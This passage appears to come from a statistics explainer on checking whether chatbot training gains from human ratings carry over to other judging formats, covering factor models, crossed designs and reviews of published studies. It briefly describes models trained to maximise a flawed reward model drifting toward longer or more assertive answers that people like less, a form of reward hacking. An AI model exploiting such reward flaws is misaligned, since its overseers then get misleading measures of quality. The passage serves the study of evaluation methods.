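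The company can find out by changing one attribute at a time. It takes 200 answers and makes two altered copies of each. An editor puts a factual error into the first copy without changing its structure, and muddles the sentences in the second without changing any facts. Different raters score each version. Suppose the average scores change like this:

| Edit | Change in accuracy rating | Change in clarity rating |
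|---|---|---|
| Factual error added | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Sentences muddled | −0.5 | −1.4 |

If raters distinguished the attributes, the error would lower only the accuracy rating, and the muddle would lower only the clarity rating. Here, the error also lowers clarity by 0.4 points for each point it lowers accuracy (0.6 / 1.5), and the muddle lowers accuracy by 0.36 points for each point it lowers clarity (0.5 / 1.4).

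These figures help to interpret the gain from training. Let a and c be the gains that come from accuracy and clarity themselves. If improvements spill over as much as damage does, the ratings will rise by

accuracy: a + 0.36c

clarity: c + 0.4a

If accuracy ratings rose by 0.5 and clarity ratings by 0.2, the solution is a = 0.5 and c = 0. The answers became more accurate, and the whole rise in clarity ratings was spillover. If both ratings rose by 0.5, the solution is a = 0.38 and c = 0.35, so both attributes improved, but each by less than its rating rose.

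Someone other than the raters should confirm that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. An added error can contradict the next sentence and make the answer harder to follow, in which case a lower clarity rating would be correct. Steady clarity ratings are evidence that raters distinguish accuracy from clarity only if the accuracy ratings fall, because raters who don't notice the error will leave both ratings unchanged.

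AI judges often fail in this second way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, before and after the claims were edited. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others were small changes that human annotators agreed had altered how far it went. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the others. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases more reliably than edits that made it sound more certain.

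Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. A company that tests only for stability could therefore prefer a judge that ignores the answers.

### Splitting scores into attribute, format and noise

Measures meant to capture different things can correlate because they use the same method. Psychologists call this shared variation common-method variance. Its sources include halo and habits such as rating everything highly. In the company's matrix, accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.70 within a format but 0.52 across formats. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.18 is an estimate of how much sharing a format adds to the correlation.

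Factor models extend this reasoning to the whole matrix. They treat each score as a sum of unseen parts, or factors:

score = (loading × attribute) + (loading × format) + noise

A loading measures how strongly a factor affects a score. When all scores are on the same scale, the square of a loading is the share of the score's variation that the factor explains.

The company can work out a simple version by hand if it assumes that the loadings are the same in both formats, that each format affects both attributes equally, and that the formats share nothing except the attributes. Accuracy in one format then correlates with accuracy in the other only because of the attribute, so the attribute explains 55% of the variation in accuracy scores. For clarity it explains 60%. The format explains the extra 18% found within a format, and the rest is noise:

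| | Attribute | Format | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Clarity scores | 60% | 18% | 22% |

The model also gives the correlation between the attributes themselves, without noise or format effects: 0.52 / √(0.55 × 0.60) = 0.91. In the passing matrix it is 0.25 / √(0.65 × 0.68) = 0.38. The company's raters hardly distinguish accuracy from clarity, even though the attributes appear to explain more than half of the variation in each score.

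The assumption that the formats share nothing else is doubtful, since raters read the same answers in both. A halo that affects both ratings and comparisons becomes part of the 0.91 and looks like a real link between accuracy and clarity. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, in which people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that one general factor explained 61% of the systematic variation, the form of the questions 21.5%, and the type of fact 11.5%. The general factor could have been technical knowledge or, because both kinds of question were multiple-choice, skill at multiple-choice tests. These percentages don't show which it was, and Campbell and Fiske recommend adding methods that differ more and traits that are less alike.

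Without the simplifying assumptions, the company couldn't fit a model. Four measures produce six correlations, but the full model has ten unknowns: four attribute loadings, four format loadings, the correlation between the attributes, and the correlation between the formats. Three attributes in three formats produce 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that software fitting the full model frequently fails to find a solution or finds an impossible one, such as a negative amount of noise. This happens even with data simulated from the model. Simpler versions are more stable, but each restricts what a method effect can be, and experts disagree about which to use. One assumes that methods are uncorrelated, another leaves out one of the methods, and a third treats method effects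 as correlated errors.

Marsh and colleagues suggest returning to the original criteria with better data. Researchers would ask several questions about each attribute in each format, use the answers to remove noise, and then test whether the correlations differ as the criteria require. Marsh and colleagues applied this method to 18,047 students, with five measures, such as interest and achievement, in each of five subjects. To use it, the company would replace "How accurate is it?" with perhaps three questions, about false statements, outdated facts and unsupported claims.

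### Comparing question formats in surveys

Survey researchers have used the design to decide how to word questions. In 1991 Willem Saris and Frank Andrews published a version of the factor model that separates two faults in a question:

answer = (r × true score) + random error

true score = (v × opinion) + (m × method effect), with v² + m² = 1

The "true score" is the average answer a person would give if they could answer the same question many times without remembering their earlier answers. It has no random error but still includes the effect of the question's form. Survey researchers define a question's quality as r²v², the share of variation in the answers that comes from the opinion itself. For the company's accuracy scores, r² is 0.73 and v² is 0.75, so the quality is 0.55.

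Researchers usually need three topics and three question formats to estimate the model. They have used it on thousands of survey questions, many of them in the European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years. In *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales* (2014), Revilla, Saris and Krosnick analysed four such experiments from the survey's third round and found that agree–disagree scales with 5 points gave better data than those with 7 or 11.

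Repeating each question in the same format could not have shown this. Repetition measures r² but not v², so a longer scale could produce very consistent answers that depend heavily on how each person uses the scale. The company could run the same kind of experiment with 1–7 ratings, 0–100 ratings and comparisons, each applied to accuracy, clarity and verbosity. It would learn which format measures accuracy best, provided that the formats don't share a bias, because the model assumes that method effects are unrelated.

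### Uses on AI systems

Researchers have also applied the criteria to AI systems' own answers. Developers test chatbots with language models that play the part of a user. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined whether these simulated users have consistent personalities. Each one described itself on an 18-item questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, and wrote 18 open-ended answers, which an AI judge scored. All three methods measured the same six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness.

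For 75 simulated public figures and fictional characters, the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73 across methods. Zhang and colleagues then tested each trait and pair of methods against the first three criteria, for every combination of four models and five ways of describing the character. That made 360 tests:

| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1. Correlation across methods above zero | 99% |
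| 2. Higher than for different traits across methods | 79% |
| 3. Higher than for different traits within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Almost a third of the tests failed at least one criterion, although agreement alone would have suggested near-total success. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. All tests of respectfulness and emotional volatility passed, while only 33% of tests of creative imagination met the second criterion and 18% met the third. With users based on real chat logs, 75% of tests passed all three criteria in one dataset and 63% in the other.

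Even with a high pass rate, all the methods could share a bias, because the same model produced all three sets of answers. It might consistently apply a stereotype of a rude, volatile character, for example. The public figures and characters offer a partial check, since visitors to a website had voted on their personalities. The simulated users' questionnaire answers correlated with those votes at 0.62 on average. When the model had to infer a personality from quotations, the correlation was only roughly 0.3 to 0.4, yet questionnaire answers and situation choices still correlated with each other at 0.68 for fictional characters and 0.81 for real people. The votes are a rough standard, but the gap suggests that a model can consistently portray the wrong personality.

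Independent methods matter here as much as they do for human raters. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, correlated two personality questionnaires that 25 models had filled in about themselves. Two self-reports are similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. The sample was also small, and with 25 models a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.75. The study used human ratings of the models' behaviour as a separate check. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that self-reports and AI judges' ratings can share variation that doesn't appear in human ratings.

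The same question about attributes arises with benchmarks. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a factor model may find one large factor that looks like general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that, in scores from a public leaderboard, this factor was mostly a proxy for the size of the language model. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities and measurement error affect scores. This model removed the dominant factor, fitted the scores better than an ordinary factor model, and predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a size-based method that ignored measurement error.

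The company can use this idea when it suspects a particular common cause. If longer answers get higher scores on every attribute, it can add length to the factor model and see how much of the 0.91 correlation between accuracy and clarity remains. A large drop would suggest that raters were partly responding to length, or that longer answers really were more accurate and clearer. To tell these apart, the company would have to change the length of an answer without changing its facts or clarity.

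## Testing whether a training gain carries over to another format

The company trained its chatbot on ratings, so it has to test the gain directly rather than rely on how well the formats agree about other answers. A cheap test is to have new raters choose between answers from before and after the training. For a more informative test, the company can also train a second chatbot on comparisons and have raters judge both chatbots in both formats.

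### The crossed design

The company starts with one base chatbot and one set of prompts and answers. Some raters score the answers from 1 to 7, and others pick the better answer in each pair. The company trains one copy of the base chatbot on the ratings and another on the comparisons, with the same method and amount of training. It then writes new prompts, collects answers from the base chatbot and both trained copies, and recruits new raters. Half of these raters score the new answers and half compare them.

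The copies must get the same amount of training, because a chatbot trained harder to maximize its reward usually changes more, whichever format people use to judge it. Training results also vary by chance, so the company should repeat each copy's training several times if it can afford to. Otherwise, one lucky run could be mistaken for an effect of format.

The design produces four gains over the base chatbot, one for each combination of training format and judging format. Their average is the main effect of training. If all four are clearly above zero, both chatbots improved however people judged them. The interaction measures how far each chatbot does best in its own format:

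interaction = (lead of the comparison-trained chatbot when people compare) − (its lead when people rate)

The next table shows what different causes would produce, with invented gains in standard deviations.

| What training changed | Trained on ratings, rated | Trained on ratings, compared | Trained on comparisons, rated | Trained on comparisons, compared | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
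| Quality, or a shared bias | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Format artifacts only | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Half quality, half artifacts | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Quality, but comparisons register only half of it | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

If each gain is made up of a part that carries over to the other format and an artifact that appears only in the training format, the interaction equals the sum of the two artifacts. A bias shared by both formats also carries over, so the interaction can be zero even when that bias is present.

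The last two rows show why the company needs the second chatbot. In both rows, the ratings-trained chatbot gains 0.33 when people rate and 0.17 when they compare. With that chatbot alone, the company couldn't tell whether half of the gain was an artifact or whether comparisons are less sensitive than ratings. The comparison-trained chatbot distinguishes these explanations, because less sensitive comparisons would shrink its gain too.

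### How large a transferred gain should be

The size of the rating gain predicts how often people should prefer the new answers, so showing only that they prefer them more than half the time is a weak test.

The company's gain is d = 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 standard deviations. The 59% win rate mentioned at the start follows if scores form a bell curve and old and new answers get independent scores. The difference between a new score and an old one then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2 = 1.70. The new answer wins when that difference is above zero, which happens with probability

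Φ(0.4/1.70) = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.59

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Running the formula backwards turns an observed win rate into the rating gain it would imply:

| Win rate of the new answers | Equivalent rating gain | Compared with the 0.4 points observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None of the gain carried over |
| 55% | 0.2 | About half carried over |
| 59% | 0.4 | All of it carried over |
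| 72% | 1.0 | Comparisons show a gain two and a half times as large |

A win rate of 50% suggests that the training gain was an artifact of the ratings, provided the company collected enough comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 60%, so full transfer remains possible. An 80% chance of telling full transfer from none requires about 225 prompts, and the same chance of telling full transfer from half requires about 900. Careless raters are unlikely to explain a 50% win rate, because even if they picked at random a fifth of the time, full transfer would still produce an expected win rate of 57%.

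A win rate of 59% is what real quality predicts, and also what a bias of equal strength in both formats predicts.

A win rate of 72%, compared with the predicted 59%, means that the two formats give different sizes for the gain. This may have harmless causes. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and some prompts get high scores whichever chatbot answers. If old and new scores for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the predicted win rate becomes Φ(d/√(2(1 − ρ))), which is 63% for a correlation of 0.5 and 70% for 0.8. Rater noise could also explain part of the difference. If half of the variance in scores is noise and people made no random errors when comparing, the prediction would rise from 59% to 63%. Ratings may also have bunched near 7 and hidden part of a real gain.

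Training may instead have produced only a small, consistent difference, such as neater headings, that people notice mainly when they see two answers together. The company can check by having raters score both answers side by side. If the new answers win 72% of the time but lead by only 0.2 points, most of those wins are narrow.

The predicted win rate also depends on how the company counts ties. With whole-number scores, the model above gives 48% wins, 30% losses and 23% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 59%, while dropping ties gives 62%. The company should choose one rule before it looks at the results, and use it for both the predicted and observed rates.

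### The 2023 experiment

The best-of-64 experiment by Bansal and colleagues used a crossed design, but the training judgments came from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people, because human judgments would have cost too much. The researchers took about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, write five answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice flipped.

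They trained a reward model on each set of judgments, leaving out tied comparisons, and used each model to pick one of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts. Crowd workers compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by scoring both answers, with the higher score winning, or by choosing between them. A tie counted as half a win.

When people compared, an unselected Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2% and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. In percentage points, the gains reported earlier were:

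| Reward model | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The conversion used above puts the gains under comparison at about 0.20 and 0.41 standard deviations, on either side of the company's 0.33.

The comparison-trained model led the ratings-trained model by 5.9 points when people compared and trailed it by 0.7 when they rated, so the interaction is 5.9 − (−0.7) = 6.6 points. Under the simple model above, the ratings-trained model's gain carried over with no visible artifact, while about 6.9 points of the comparison-trained model's 11.2-point gain depended on the judging format.

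These estimates are imprecise. A win rate near 40% on 553 prompts has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/553), or 2.1 points. The base chatbot's win rates cancel out of the interaction, which leaves the four win rates of the selected answers. If those are independent, the standard error of the interaction is 2.1 × √4 = 4.2 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 15. If there were no true interaction, chance would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine.

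The four win rates weren't independent. They came from the same prompts and the same rival, and both reward models chose from the same kind of pool, which probably makes the true standard error smaller than the formula's estimate. Ties also reduce it, while differences between training runs, which the formula ignores, increase it. Based on a standard error of 4.2 points, the company would need about 1,750 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 6.6 points.

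The evidence for the main effect is stronger. On the same assumptions, only one of the four gains, the 11.2-point one, is more than two standard errors from zero. But the four gains average 6.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall improvement.

Ratings may also be less sensitive to differences between answers, because raters who score answers separately often give both the same number, and counting each tie as half a win pulls win rates towards 50%. That would shrink both models' gains under ratings by a similar proportion, but the ratings-trained model's gain hardly shrank. Still, each gain has an error of about 3 points, so some loss of sensitivity could easily have gone unnoticed.

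Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in several ways, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. They changed the reward model to RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model. They also trained a RoBERTa model on ratings converted into wins and losses, so that both reward models learned with the same formula. In another variation, instead of selecting from 64 answers each time, they trained Alpaca-7B on answers that the reward models had selected for 5,000 prompts.

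| Version | Lead of the comparison-trained model when the judge compared | Its lead when the judge rated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, human judges | 5.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa reward models | 3.4 | −5.7 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa, same training formula | 2.3 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
| Alpaca trained on selected answers | 1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 |

All four interactions are in the same direction. The third row is the most useful addition because it suggests that the advantage in the matching format comes partly from the judgments themselves, not just from the mathematics of the reward model. The last row is the closest to how a company trains a chatbot, and its interaction is small. There, both trained chatbots gained more when the judge compared responses (5.1 points for the ratings-trained one and 6.4 for the other) than when it rated them (2.1 and 1.1), which is some evidence that ratings were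 indeed less sensitive.

The three repetitions are not independent tests, however, because they reuse the same training judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo also both supplied those judgments and evaluated the results, so any quirk in how it makes comparisons would affect both steps and inflate the interaction. The original experiment avoids this problem by using human judges, so its row deserves the most weight.

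The experiment does not show whether human judgments would have trained similar reward models. It is also a poor guide to which format is better for training, because the comparisons cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150. Alpaca-7B was also a weak model, even for 2023. When nearly all of a chatbot's answers are competent, a reward model has fewer obvious mistakes to remove, so a larger share of the gain could come from features that only one format rewards. The company would have to repeat the experiment on its own chatbot to find out whether this happens.

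### Training on comparisons and judging separate attributes

An earlier experiment used human judgments for both training and evaluation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. People then compared the models' summaries with ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries 43% of the time.

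The researchers also changed the format, asking raters to score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the post, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on comparisons beat the imitation models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Summaries from the larger model trained on comparisons, which has 6.7 billion parameters, received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for those from an imitation model of the same size.

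These figures allow a rough check on the size of the transferred gain. Suppose overall quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for each source, and a summary gets a 7 when its quality passes some threshold. Then the shares scoring 7, 45% and 23%, place the model's summaries an average of 0.61 standard deviations above the human ones. With d as that difference, the formula Φ(d/√2) predicts that people comparing the two would choose the model's summary 67% of the time, and they chose it about 70% of the time. The gain therefore seems to be nearly the same size in both formats, although the calculation uses only the top score and depends on the bell curve.

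Part of that gain came from length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models came to write the longest ones allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for the larger model's summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's lead over the imitation model.

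A company can make a similar adjustment by fitting

log-odds that the new answer wins = a + b × ln(new length/old length)

When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero, so a gives the win rate at equal length. Suppose the company's new answers are 20% longer and win 59% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.36. If b is 1, length contributes ln(1.2) = 0.18. That leaves 0.18 for a, or a win rate of about 55% at equal length. Estimating b requires pairs that vary in relative length, including some where the new answer is shorter. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), partly so that the lengths would overlap enough for this kind of analysis.

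The adjustment for length can remove too much. A longer summary may include an important fact that a shorter one omits, and the adjustment then counts the value of that fact as an effect of length. This matters here because coverage improved most, and extra words should help coverage more than any other attribute. The adjusted 65% is best read as the preference that remains after removing every benefit of length, including the benefit of covering more important facts.

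The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When someone edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the reward model's scores, so it can exaggerate a preference that is only mild among raters. A gain can therefore fail to carry over because of an error in the reward model, even if both rating formats are sound.

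That risk grows with the amount of training. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of models that drifted increasingly far from the starting point. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less even though the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually predicted reward was negatively correlated with people's preferences. A company that checks transfer only once, early in training, could get a good result that no longer holds after further training, so it should repeat the test on several saved versions of the chatbot.

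The Reddit-trained model also summarized news articles without any training on news. Its summaries were about half as long as those of an equally large model trained on news summaries, but their ratings were close.

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* did not train a second model on ratings, so its experiment cannot estimate an interaction between training format and evaluation format. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper said that, as far as they could tell, the people who supplied the training comparisons also did the final evaluation. The researchers had trained their raters to agree with them and kept the good ones for the whole project. This makes the judgments more reliable, but if the same people did both, a taste peculiar to them would raise the results in both formats.

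### Reward models trained on matched ratings and comparisons

The reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were trained on human judgments in both formats of the same prompts and answers, which is the training half of the crossed design. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model must give the known better answer a higher score in each of 2,985 pairs.

How the researchers used the comparisons mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The model trained on comparisons reached 91.5% accuracy when they ignored the strength of each preference, and 92.7% when they multiplied each pair's penalty by 1, 2 or 3 to reflect that strength. The ratings-trained model reached 93.0%, but with this many pairs, a gap of 0.3 points is too small to interpret. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so all of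 these figures are probably a little high.

Training on both kinds of judgment worked best. Continuing from the ratings-trained model with the weighted comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two formats contain complementary information. Their data support that reading, because raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. However, the combined model also had more training, which could account for some of the improvement.

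RewardBench only tests whether a reward model can identify the better answer, so it can't show whether either model does best in its own format. The same people also gave both kinds of judgment in the same task, which makes the two sets of training data more alike than they would be with separate raters.

Wang and colleagues then trained chatbots and tested them, this time with different judging formats. MT-Bench scores each response from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval and Arena Hard compare pairs of responses. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was the judge for all three. The team trained three versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One learned directly from the comparisons in the training data through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The other two learned from the best combined reward model through the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and REINFORCE, respectively.

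| Chatbot | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena Hard win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% | 1,502 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% | 2,200 |

The REINFORCE chatbot improved on all three benchmarks. Its answers were 27% longer, but its large gain on AlpacaEval remained after that benchmark's adjustment for length.

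The DPO chatbot's results are harder to interpret. It was trained on comparisons, but its clearest gain was in single scores. In comparisons, it rose by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval, which could be chance, and fell by 2.9 on Arena Hard. If the gain were an artifact of the comparison format, it would have been clearer in comparisons than in single scores.

The format may have had little to do with this result. The three benchmarks use different prompts, and Wang and colleagues consulted MT-Bench when choosing which saved versions to keep, which gave them an advantage on that benchmark. A company that reports results from one benchmark that uses scores and another that uses comparisons has the same problem. If the results differ, it can't tell whether the prompts or the formats are responsible. The results may also agree only because a single AI judge applied the same preferences to both benchmarks.

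### Shorter and longer rating scales

A company could also change the number of points on its scale. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how this affects training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that chatbot answers to prompts about gender were toxic.

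The researchers then made two coarser versions of the data. One had three points (disagree, neutral and agree), and the other had two and left out neutral ratings. They trained seven language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1, and the average reductions were:

| Training scale | Reduction in toxicity |
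|---|---|
| Five points | 0.242 |
| Three points | 0.225 |
| Two points | 0.198 |

The five-point data reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point data. The difference between the five-point and three-point data is less certain. Ali and colleagues call it marginal, and it is less than half as large as the difference between the five-point and two-point data, but they report almost the same p-value for it (0.0140, compared with 0.0141).

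All three versions produced a clear improvement with a new judge and a new scale. The gain carried over, in a sense, from people's agreement ratings to an AI judge's scores. Two human experts checked the AI judge on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time across toxicity and a second attribute, emotional awareness.

The experiment can't show how the number of points affects the way people answer, because everyone used the five-point scale. Someone who chose "neutral" never had to decide between yes and no, and the two-point version dropped that rating. The results instead measure the loss from discarding information after collecting it. People asked a yes-or-no question might think harder about borderline answers, or they might guess. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may not preserve their meaning, and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

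The company could do that by giving separate groups of raters the two-point, three-point and five-point questions about the same answers. It would then train one chatbot on each set of ratings and have new raters judge every chatbot on all three scales. This would produce nine gains instead of four. If each chatbot did best on the scale it was trained on, the number of points would be creating an artifact. If the five-point chatbot did best on every scale, the longer scale would be a better source of training data.

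## Changing irrelevant features to expose a bias that formats share

None of the company's checks so far can distinguish better answers from answers that raters prefer in every format for another reason, such as a more confident tone. To test whether tone has this effect, the company can make an answer sound more confident without changing what it says, and see whether people judge it more favourably.

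### The fixed-quality test

The company first looks for features that training changed, because a bias can explain the gain only if the new answers have more of whatever triggers it. It might count words, bulleted lists, compliments to the user and hedges such as "probably". Suppose the new answers contain half as many hedges. The company then has an editor write a more confident version of each of 200 old answers.

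One group of raters scores the answers, another compares them, and a third rates their accuracy and clarity. No rater sees both versions of an answer, because someone who notices that only the tone differs may guess the purpose of the test. So in the comparisons, raters judge each version against the same third answer, and the company checks which version they prefer to it more often. If the confident versions do better in all the formats, the formats share a bias, but if they do better in only one, the cause is an artifact of that format.

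Which features should not matter depends on what the company means by quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Reward models also preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Preferring lists is therefore an error if quality means accuracy, but not if it means what people prefer.

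### Confirming that quality did not change

An editor can easily change more than the tone. For instance, Answer B about the South African president advised the user to check a recent source, and a confident version that drops this advice loses something useful. So before the test, someone other than the raters should list the facts, advice and justified doubts in each version and confirm that the lists match.

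A program can check some kinds of quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used prompts with three formatting instructions, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", and used a program to confirm that answers followed them. The program checked only formatting, so it could miss changes in content. In one example, the more assertive version of an answer about Arctic weather still followed the instructions but no longer explained that the midnight sun means 24 hours of daylight. The AI judges had to assess formatting alone, so the omission shouldn't have affected their verdict, but it would spoil a test of overall quality.

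When language models rewrite answers, they also tidy them up without being asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with film reviews, whose reward shouldn't depend on whether they start with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6.

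Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect, which is zero. The company can do the same by having a model rewrite each answer to sound more confident, then rewrite the result to sound plain again, and comparing the two rewrites. This works if the model makes the same unintended changes in both rewrites, and if those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the tone.

Adjusting for a feature statistically, as in the length control for summaries, uses differences that already exist between answers, so it can attribute the effects of other qualities to length. For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found a much larger effect of length when they compared long answers with short ones than when they rewrote answers twice. Much of the apparent length bias therefore came from other differences between the answers. Adjustment still has the advantage of using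 answers the chatbot actually wrote.

### Confident wording and factual errors

The best-known evidence that people have such a bias comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers asked five chatbots for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others an instruction to be cautious and uncertain. One group of crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 5, another marked several kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also marked errors in 300 answers themselves.

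The share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals, was:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so asking raters to check facts was not enough to prevent this.

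The hidden instructions didn't hold quality fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers' marks are therefore needed to show that the crowd workers weren't simply noticing a real difference in accuracy. These marks cover only about 60 answers per instruction, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two answers and could be chance. But the crowd workers' marks imply that assertive answers contained half as many errors as ordinary ones, and nothing in the researchers' marks suggests a difference like that.

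The evidence on overall scores is less clear. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 even though different people gave them, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores regardless of tone.

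A company that compared overall scores with error counts would have found that they agreed, because both favoured the assertive answers. The multitrait-multimethod matrix could also miss this shared bias. Suppose a confident tone makes answers seem more accurate in both ratings and comparisons but doesn't affect how clear they seem. Accuracy judgments would then agree across formats and differ from clarity judgments, as the matrix requires, even though raters would partly be judging tone.

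Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other chatbots at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the chatbots differed in many other ways.

### Are scores more robust than comparisons?

Tripathi and colleagues asked whether AI judges are easier to distract in one format than in the other. They recorded which answer four open-weight judges, two Llama models and two Qwen models, each preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and counted a flip if the judge now preferred it.

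| Added feature | Flips in comparisons | Flips in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

They conclude that scoring is more robust. But coarse scores could produce the same pattern even if the bias were equally strong in both formats. Suppose the losing answers trail by 0 to 1 point on a judge's underlying scale, with every gap equally likely, and rewriting them in an assertive tone adds 0.35 points. In a comparison, the rewritten answer wins in the 35% of pairs where the gap was below 0.35. With whole-number scores, it gets a higher score only if a rounding boundary also falls between the two answers, which happens in about 6% of pairs (0.35²/2).

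The tie rates show that the scores were coarse. For pairs that the researchers treated as following the formatting instructions equally well, scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare a tie. If the pairs were equal, a tie was the correct verdict, which counts in favour of scoring. But an answer that follows every instruction deserves a 7 out of 7, and a judge that gives it a 7 can't score the flattering version higher, so some of the ties may have occurred only because the scale stops at 7.

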